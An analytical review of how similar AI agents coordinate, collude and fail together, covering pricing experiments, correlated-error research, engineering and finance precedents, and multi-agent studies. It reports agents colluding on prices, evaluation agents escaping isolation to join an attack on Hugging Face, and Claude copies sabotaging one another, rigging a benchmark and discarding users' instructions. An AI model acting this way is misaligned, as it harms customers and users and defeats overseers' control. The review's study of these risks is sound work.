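Randomness can replace some of the variety among agents. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Two copies of the same model matched only 12% of the time, and different models matched 3% of the time, about as rarely as people who were trying to differ. Turning up the randomness in the models' output also reduced unwanted matches, but it made the models worse at matching when matching was the goal.

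*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without communication. Each model knew that the other players were copies of it. The scale runs from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 is a benchmark for players who choose independently. In a simple anti-coordination game, that benchmark is choosing at random. Most models scored above 0 in coordination games. In anti-coordination games, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by choosing at random.

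The two leading commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have let a capable model break the tie. But Sinishaw and colleagues can't tell how much of the advantage comes from capability, because the commercial models ran on different systems and for different numbers of trials. They also left both out of the team games because of cost. The smaller models did much worse in teams, and with three actions to choose from, most scored below the benchmark in nearly every type of game.

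### Crowding among copies of Claude

Unwanted matches also occur when agents do longer tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their separate copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", so two agents picked at random from the 30 would clash at least 35% of the time, even though their choice of names was almost unlimited. When another group had to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Although they could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

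In a more damaging case, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic presents this as a failure of conformity, but different models might have done the same thing, and the experiment had no mixed group for comparison. An agent that waits while others send 30 requests a second may never get a turn, so each agent has a reason to copy the most aggressive one. Limiting how often each agent can send requests would address the problem directly, whichever models the agents use.

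Identical agents can also behave differently if something distinguishes them. Suppose ten copies of a model each pick one of ten servers. If they all pick the same one, nine servers are idle. If they choose at random, about 6.5 servers are in use on average. If each agent has a number and takes the server with that number, all ten are in use. A simple rule for dividing the work can therefore reduce crowding more than variety among models does.

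In Anthropic's pricing experiments, the agents' similarity helped them and hurt their customers. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, since they will have different information and won't all be Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

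### Should competition policy preserve variety?

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of pricing algorithm, and that merger reviews consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike, for example by making them discount future profit at more similar rates. Their result on unequal data supports the approach the US Justice Department took in its settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' private data in setting prices.

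A rule that only required agents to come from different suppliers could easily fail to prevent collusion. Sellers earned more in a market that mixed Gemini and Claude, which come from different companies, than the average for the two markets that used only one of them. Models of different sizes colluded almost as well as models of the same size. A regulator would need to know how particular algorithms behave together, and Lee expects any ranking of today's models to go out of date as companies replace them.

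Firms may also undo the policy, because sellers have a reason to choose similar algorithms if these keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether variety would survive once firms anticipate this. Penalties are also hard to target. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced just below it. A regulator that looked for the most profitable firm would therefore miss the one that did most to raise prices.

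In a market where the same agents set prices and arrange deliveries with one another, variety among the agents could disrupt the deliveries as well as collusion on prices.

Regulators could instead act on collusion directly. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. But instructions may not work reliably, and outsiders would struggle to check that a firm had given them. In *Institutional AI*, a written ban barely lowered the average collusion score, from 3.10 to 3.02. Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions cut it to 1.82, and they worked on both same-model and mixed pairs. However, these measures depend on a program that recognises the pattern of collusion, and agents could learn to stay just below its thresholds.

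## When does similarity make many agents fail at once?

Similar agents tend to pick the same option when they need to spread out. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so a fault that would otherwise affect one agent can stop hundreds. An average failure rate doesn't show this risk, because agents that fail together may fail no more often than agents that fail separately.

### How correlation changes the worst case

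Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each fails on 1% of days. On average, one agent fails per day, regardless of how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, five or more agents fail on about one day in 300, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If the agents are identical and all receive the same inputs, none fail on 99% of days and all 100 fail on the remaining 1%, which is three or four days a year.

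Most real groups fall between these extremes. Let p be the chance that an agent fails and r the correlation between two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

In an earlier example, two agents were each wrong on 10% of cases and both wrong on 8%, which gives an r of about 0.78. The table shows the chance that both fail for other values.

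| Each agent fails | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Multiplying two agents' failure rates gives a poor estimate of the chance that both fail when the agents are reliable. With an r of only 0.1, the true chance is about twice the product when each agent fails 10% of the time, and about 100 times the product when each fails 0.1% of the time.

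In a group of N agents, the variance of the number that fail is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For the company's 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 1 if r is 0, 3.3 if r is 0.1 and 10 if r is 1. A small correlation has a large effect because it applies to every pair.

Whether agents fail at the same time matters when people or other agents have to cover for the ones that fail, since a team able to take over from five agents can't take over from 100. It also matters when agents check one another's work. It doesn't matter if 100 simultaneous failures do exactly 100 times the harm of one.

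### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Long before language models, engineers designed some aircraft, including the Airbus A320, to run several versions of their flight software so that one bug wouldn't disable every version. Engineers initially hoped that programs written by teams that never spoke to each other would fail independently.

The best-known test is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 test, described in *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). They ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Groups of three that decided by majority vote were still ten times as reliable on average as a single version, but some groups did worse than the best single versions.

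Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before why this happens. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two programs are written independently, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)². For an input X picked at random, the chance is

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

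In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, no program fails on 99% of inputs. On each of the rest, a randomly chosen program has between a 0.1 and 0.7 chance of failing. Such a program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but both actually fail on 0.37%, which is 110 times as often. When the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

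### How different designs can beat independence

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as in different languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)]·E[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)]

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose a company uses AI agents to check invoices, half of which are typed and half handwritten. Design A misses 2% of errors in typed invoices and 18% in handwritten ones, while design B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If the company uses two separately built agents of design A, 1.64% of errors get past both, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. If it uses one agent of each design, only 0.36% get past both, because each design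 is strong where the other is weak.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, since they rarely know where each method is weak. But if two methods are equally reliable and tend to fail on somewhat different inputs, one program from each will on average be more reliable than two from the same method, even when the covariance is positive.

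Differences among agents help when one success is enough, but they can make a majority vote worse. Suppose three checkers review the same 100 cases and each fails on two. If all three fail on cases 1 and 2, the majority is wrong on two cases. If one fails on cases 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3, the majority is wrong on three.

AI has made it much cheaper to produce different versions of a program, but it hasn't made their failures independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) concludes that variety among programs written by language models can improve reliability, even though their failures are still correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers who share training or reference materials tend to misread a task in the same way. Language models also share a great deal of training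 material. The paper cites research by Bishop that traced many common faults to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Using different models doesn't fix these problems when they all receive the same specification.

### Can a better algorithm lead to worse decisions?

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that, in a model of hiring, a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

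Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm can ask its own interviewer to rank them or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. An interviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. For the algorithm, these chances are 60%, 20% and 20%. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

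| | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses an interviewer** | 41.25% | 38% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 41.25% if both had kept their interviewers. If the algorithm ranks that applicant last, neither firm hires them. With two interviewers, the firm that hires second gets a separate opinion, so it sometimes hires the outstanding applicant after the first firm's interviewer has missed them.

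The outstanding applicant has the best chance of getting a job (85.5%) when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses an interviewer. That arrangement isn't stable, because the firm with the interviewer would gain by switching to the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap can arise for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking must on average be better than the second choice in that same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking meet both conditions, but in others sharing a ranking does no harm, and in a few cases it helps.

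The loss is usually small. In one example, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another example, with three firms, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552.

Later theory mostly suggests that this loss is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that giving firms the option to share an algorithm can do only modest harm overall if they choose rationally whether to use it. It also shows that firms that share an algorithm can hire well if the algorithm averages many independent estimates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for its own model of a hiring market. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results improve greatly when firms take their rivals into account instead of simply following the ranking.

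These models measure the average quality of hires on normal days. They mostly leave out cases where every firm rejects an applicant for the same bad reason, or where the shared algorithm breaks.

### How correlated are today's models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. On a harder set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

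Models from the same company agreed more than others, as did models with the same architecture. Even after accounting for these features, the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched. Buying from two leading companies may therefore provide less protection than it seems to. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public link between the two.

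These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They are not estimates of r, which also depends on how often both are wrong. Matching wrong answers are a particular problem when one model checks another, because they look like confirmation, while different wrong answers would at least reveal an error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel question as a possible warning sign. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them.

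They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. This comparison overstates the harm, since firms should agree to some extent. Twenty perfect judges of the same applicants for the same job would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The simulation shows that applying to more firms helps less when their models are correlated, but not how many of the rejections were mistakes.

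Errors in models' forecasts seem to be even more closely correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

If forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts multiplies the error variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging the forecasts of three models with an r of 0.77 cuts the variance by only 15%, compared with 53% for three people with an r of 0.2.

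However, part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measured errors. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if neither had any bias, because their errors would be identical on every question. The human figures come from other research, so the questions may also have differed. The three models date from 2024 and probably share many blind spots, but 0.77 likely overstates how many.

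### What counts as independent?

Any measure of correlation between two models compares how they behave with how one would expect them to behave if they were independent. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the measured correlation depends heavily on that expectation.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. Then both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions, even if their errors are independent within each half. This gives a correlation of 0.14 between their errors, which disappears once an analyst accounts for difficulty.

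Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean that the models are not a monoculture, but difficulty is estimated from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost uncorrelated. Adding other companies' models revealed the correlation among OpenAI's, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

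The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how often two checkers will both fail needs the 6.25%, regardless of whether hard questions or shared training caused the failures. This is the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, where the problem comes entirely from varying difficulty. A company deciding whether to replace one of its checkers with a different model needs to know how much correlation remains after accounting for difficulty, because a new model won't make a hard question easier.

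### Limits of training several models on one dataset

Companies could try to make failures less correlated by training several models separately, but those models will often have learned from the same data. How far models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together depends on where their errors come from (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026, *Monoculture Robust Learning*).

Some errors come from randomness in training, so a model retrained on the same data might get the same case right. For these errors, if the training method meets a certain condition, the chance that all the models fail on a case shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

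Other errors come from the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual finances but a good record of repayment. A dataset of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If so, every model trained on it may reject these applicants, however many models there are. With 5,000 loans, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, reducing the chance of such a shared failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows roughly in proportion to log(1/γ).

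Training each model on its own sample is the surest way to get independent errors. If a model trained on one sample has a 20% chance of failing on a case, three models trained on three separate samples of the same size have a 0.8% chance of all failing, but they need three times as much data. These results are about simple classifiers and worst cases, so they don't provide figures for language models. They suggest, though, that companies whose models learn from much the same internet text can't expect independent errors just because they trained their models separately.

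### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that traded by computer model suffered record losses, although the overall stock market was fairly calm. The funds bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so they could profit whether the market rose or fell.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest that the quantitative funds' losses began when one or more large funds sold quickly, probably to raise cash. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. The sellers also closed their bets against other shares by buying those shares, which pushed their prices up. Funds with similar positions lost money on both the shares they owned and the shares they had bet against, and some had to sell too, which caused more losses.

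In a second article, Khandani and Lo (2011) used trade records to date two waves of selling. The first lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and the second ran from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also found signs that market makers began withdrawing on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers.

According to Khandani and Lo, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible in the lifetime of the universe. The standard deviation estimates probably didn't account for the chance that many similar funds would sell at once.

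The funds' holdings were secret, so Khandani and Lo inferred all this from simulations of a typical strategy. If they are right, the danger came from how many funds had nearly the same portfolio and nearly the same rule for cutting losses. Each fund's portfolio and rule may have been sensible, with no mistake in any model.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that a power failure on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

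Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that they have made the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a response.

The same caution works well when one light fails. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each needs help 1% of the time, and the support team can handle 50 requests at once. If the cars need help independently, about ten are asking at any moment, and the team will almost never be overwhelmed. If a blackout makes 20% of them ask at the same time, the team has 200 requests and can handle a quarter of them. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo did not say how many cars were waiting.)

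Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

A mix of companies might have limited the damage, since each would have had its own rules and support team. But every company's cars would have faced the same dark traffic lights, so the benefit would have depended on how many of them also stopped for advice. Uniformity did make the repair easier, because Waymo could announce a single update to let the whole fleet cross dark junctions "more decisively". A mistake in that update would also have reached the whole fleet.

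Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, who argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That proof would require testing the whole fleet and the people who support it, not just one car at a time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack and about 500 did not.

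Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, treats this as a correlated failure, meaning that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too. The number of agents that joined doesn't establish this by itself, because about 700 of the 1,200 would also have joined if each had independently had a 58% chance of doing so. Better evidence is that some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason for continuing.

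It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to encounter the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have been mostly agents inclined to join. That might also explain why there was no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cyber tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use.

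Anderson distinguishes between bad behaviour that spreads from agent to agent and bad behaviour that something in a shared environment triggers in many agents at once.

### The regulator's dilemma

Companies often become alike because each is trying to be safe. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in banking. A bank that spreads its money over many investments is less likely to fail. But if all banks do this, they end up with much the same investments, and whatever ruins one is likely to ruin the rest.

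Take two banks and two investments. In a given year, each investment independently has a 9% chance of a moderate loss and a 1% chance of a severe one. A moderate loss ruins a bank that has all its money in that investment, while a severe loss ruins any bank with at least half its money there. A bank that has split its money evenly also fails if both investments have moderate losses in the same year.

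| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different investment | 10% | 1% |
| Each bank holds half of both | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Splitting the money makes each bank much safer but nearly triples the chance that both fail. A regulator who looks at one bank at a time would approve. Because single failures become much rarer, a regulator who cares about the whole system would object only if both banks failing is more than ten times as bad as one failing. Similarity therefore isn't always the worse choice.

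Companies face a similar choice when they buy AI models. Suppose the best model fails on 1% of days and ten others each fail independently on 2%. If ten delivery firms all use the best model, there are on average 0.1 failures a day. If each uses a different one of the others, there are 0.2. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the firms should all use the best model. But if harm grows with the square of the number of firms that fail on the same day, because customers can't switch to a rival that has failed too, the shared model causes about four times as much harm on average. No firm has a reason to choose a worse model to reduce this harm, because it would fail more often and the benefit would go mainly to its rivals' customers.

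### Do model diversity and segmentation help?

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse what can reduce these risks. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. They distinguish contagion, in which one agent's failure spreads to others, from a common shock, in which a fault in a shared model affects all the agents that use it.

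Segmentation reduces contagion by limiting which agents can affect one another. Suppose each agent exchanges messages with six others, and a malicious instruction has a 30% chance of taking hold in each agent that receives it. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.8 others on average, so the problem can spread through the whole fleet. Cutting contacts to three reduces this to 0.9, and an outbreak that begins with one agent reaches about ten on average before it dies out. The effect would be the same if each agent kept six contacts but half of them ran on a different model that was immune to the instruction.

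Neither segmentation nor adding more agents helps against a common shock. If each agent fails 1% of the time and failures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the share that fails is 3.3% for 100 agents and about 3.1% for a million. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would drop from 1% to 0.01%. Nagaraj and Lee call the part that adding agents can't remove a floor. They argue that the only ways to lower it are to prevent the dangerous action or to depend less on the shared model. Using different models therefore helps only if they don't share the fault, and Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this is true of the leading models.

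Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring can't protect against irreversible harm, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer can't intercept an irreversible action. Where a person or program can hold a payment before it goes out, the assumption is false and checking is useful. Because their numbers are illustrative, Nagaraj and Lee explain how the remedies work but not how much each would achieve.

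Attackers can also gain more from the same effort in a monoculture, because a method that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them. In one theoretical model, firms also spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others.

Diversity usually means accepting some less reliable agents, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. Suppose the best available checker misses 2% of errors, and two copies of it have a correlation of 0.8 in what they miss, so they both miss the same 1.6% of errors. Replacing one copy with a checker that misses 5% lowers this to about 1% if the correlation between the two is 0.3. If the correlation is above about 0.5, two copies of the better checker are safer. A company would therefore need to test both checkers on the same cases before buying, to measure the correlation.

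Diversity is most attractive for agents that check others, since they don't have to coordinate with the agents they check. Anderson recommends that monitoring models come from a different family than the agents they monitor, which is still unusual. Gradient Institute suggests also using human review and simple fixed rules, because these are less likely to share a language model's blind spots. Diversity is harder to justify for agents that must act together, since teams of different models in ALEM lost about a third of their coordination reward.

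A company can get some protection without using different models. It can send an update to a twentieth of its fleet and wait before updating the rest, so that a bad update doesn't reach every agent. It can also give its support team enough capacity for a day when many agents need help, or set a safe default for agents that get no answer.

Restricting a few agents may help too. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated economies, stock markets and social networks run by language models, then estimated how much each action had contributed to events such as a market crash. A few agents usually contributed most of the risk, although agents also tended to raise or lower it at the same time. Limiting the riskiest agents could therefore prevent some crashes, but a company would have to identify them in advance, and Tang and colleagues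 identified them only after the event.

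## Does raising capability change interaction risk more than changing variety does?

In experiments from 2026, replacing one model with another often changed the outcome a great deal, sometimes more than mixing models did. But more capable models weren't reliably safer. They accepted fewer bad deals and settled more conflicts peacefully, yet some withheld help from teammates when they had nothing to lose by giving it. Models also differ in caution and cooperativeness, so most of these experiments can't show how much of the change came from capability.

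### Seven small models and one scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that compete for a limited resource, such as electric cars that need charging slots. In each round, seven agents decide separately whether to request a slot. The number of slots, C, ranges from one to six. If more than C agents request one, the system overloads, and Johnson measures how often this happens.

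The agents use language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model sees how many agents asked in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A program outside the model then adds up the probabilities of all the numbers from 0 to C. If this total is m, the agent requests a slot with probability

pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

Here p is the agent's disposition. An agent with a p of 1 follows its model, so it asks for a slot when the model predicts that some will be free. An agent with a p of 0 does the opposite. Agents that learn adjust their p over time.

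Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents learn | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When slots were scarce, level 1 overloaded least and level 2 most. When there were slots for more than about 60% of the agents, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overloaded. The curves for all five levels cross where C/N, the number of slots divided by the number of agents, is about 0.5. Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning are dangerous when resources are scarce and helpful when they are plentiful. By that reasoning, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software.

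The "intelligence" in the title refers to whether agents learn, use different models and sense other agents' groups. The models stay small throughout, so none of the levels tests capability in the usual sense.

### Why the simplest agents did best

Level 1 agents follow a formula and use no language model. Each requests a slot at random with probability C/N, so average demand exactly equals the number of slots. Agents at the other levels aren't given C or N. Level 1 does well under scarcity because its agents have the right request rate built in, and their being identical has little to do with it.

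The crossover may also have a simpler explanation. The table gives the chance of overload for seven agents that ask independently, with probability C/N in one case and one half in the other.

| Slots | Each asks with probability C/N | Each asks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip a fair coin do much worse than level 1 when slots are scarce and much better when they are plentiful. The two columns cross between three and four slots, where C/N is about 0.5, even though the coin-flipping agents have no models, learning or diversity. Johnson's most sophisticated agents behaved much like this. With one slot, level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and with plentiful slots, only three or four agents asked on average. The crossover may therefore mostly reflect agents asking about half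 the time, regardless of capacity. The low overload at high capacity also meant that slots stood empty.

Johnson reports that some agents benefit while the system fails, citing certain level 5 agents that win 84% of rounds when there is only one slot. But the scoring counts holding back during an overload as a win, so an agent that never asked for a slot would have won 91.5% of those rounds without charging its car.

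### Identical and different models with learning held fixed

The fairest test of variety in this experiment compares level 2 with level 4, because agents learn at both levels but have identical models only at level 2. Under scarcity, the identical agents overloaded more, so variety reduced the danger when learning was held fixed, which is the opposite of Johnson's headline.

Johnson's explanation is that identical learners can all move together. If seven agents always make the same choice, demand jumps between zero and seven. At level 5, the agents usually split into three that followed their models' predictions, three that did the opposite, and one on its own, which makes the possible swings in demand much smaller. A rough measure of these swings is the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 49 for one group of seven and 19 for groups of three, three and one.

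In a larger test with 15 agents, letting them form groups cut overload by about 12 percentage points when there were six slots but raised it by about nine points when there were ten.

It is less clear that variety in models caused the result. Agents grouped by disposition more than by model family. One OPT model consistently joined the two Pythia models and not the other OPT model. Johnson had also spaced the agents' starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1. A population of identical models with dispositions spread this way might do just as well.

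### Larger models in the same kind of game

Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) to show that the problem isn't limited to small models. That study used commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four agents and two units of the resource, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents flipping a fair coin would have done so in 31.25%.

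Mori and Johnson suspect that larger models reason alike and so ask at the same time. But the larger models may simply have been less cautious, and asking more often would also increase overload. Even with agents acting independently, overload would rise from 53.8% to 72.5% if each asked in 74% of rounds instead of 64%.

Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' instructions and how much randomness they used. Some of their figures conflict, unless they come from different runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a cluster that averaged only 21%.

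Instructions about caution had a larger effect than model size. In games with three agents and one unit, overload was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic. These tests used only larger models, so the 64-point difference can't come from model size. But it is an effect of average caution, not of how much caution varies. Caution also had a drawback, since the agents that rarely asked went an average of 73.5 rounds without getting the resource.

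### Three copies of Claude with incompatible tasks

Anthropic ran a more realistic test of conflict, with no variety among models. In each four-hour run, three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents, all copies of the same model, disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The conflict came from their instructions, so a company couldn't have prevented it by using the same model everywhere.

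Changing the model greatly affected how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or didn't end. Anthropic suggests that the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Anthropic found that more capable models were not reliably more restrained. The Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and an agent that is better at carrying out its plans can use force sooner. A count of final outcomes leaves out earlier damage, since a run counts as a truce even if one agent locks two others out for an hour and then apologises.

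A truce may not be what the users wanted either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent assigned to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. That was much better than sabotage, but the three agents had settled a question their users might have wanted to decide. In many of the successful runs, though, the agents asked a person to step in.

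### Pooling facts and sharing code

A second Anthropic experiment tested whether agents could combine what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together showed the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the worse option because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

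In 400 runs per model, a majority of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. For the other models, the figure was 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would reach such a majority 31% of the time, so most groups gained little or nothing from their discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker models could judge the evidence but failed to pool it or to trust the agent that had it.

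In another test, newer and more capable models also coped better with a dishonest agent. The model being tested chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

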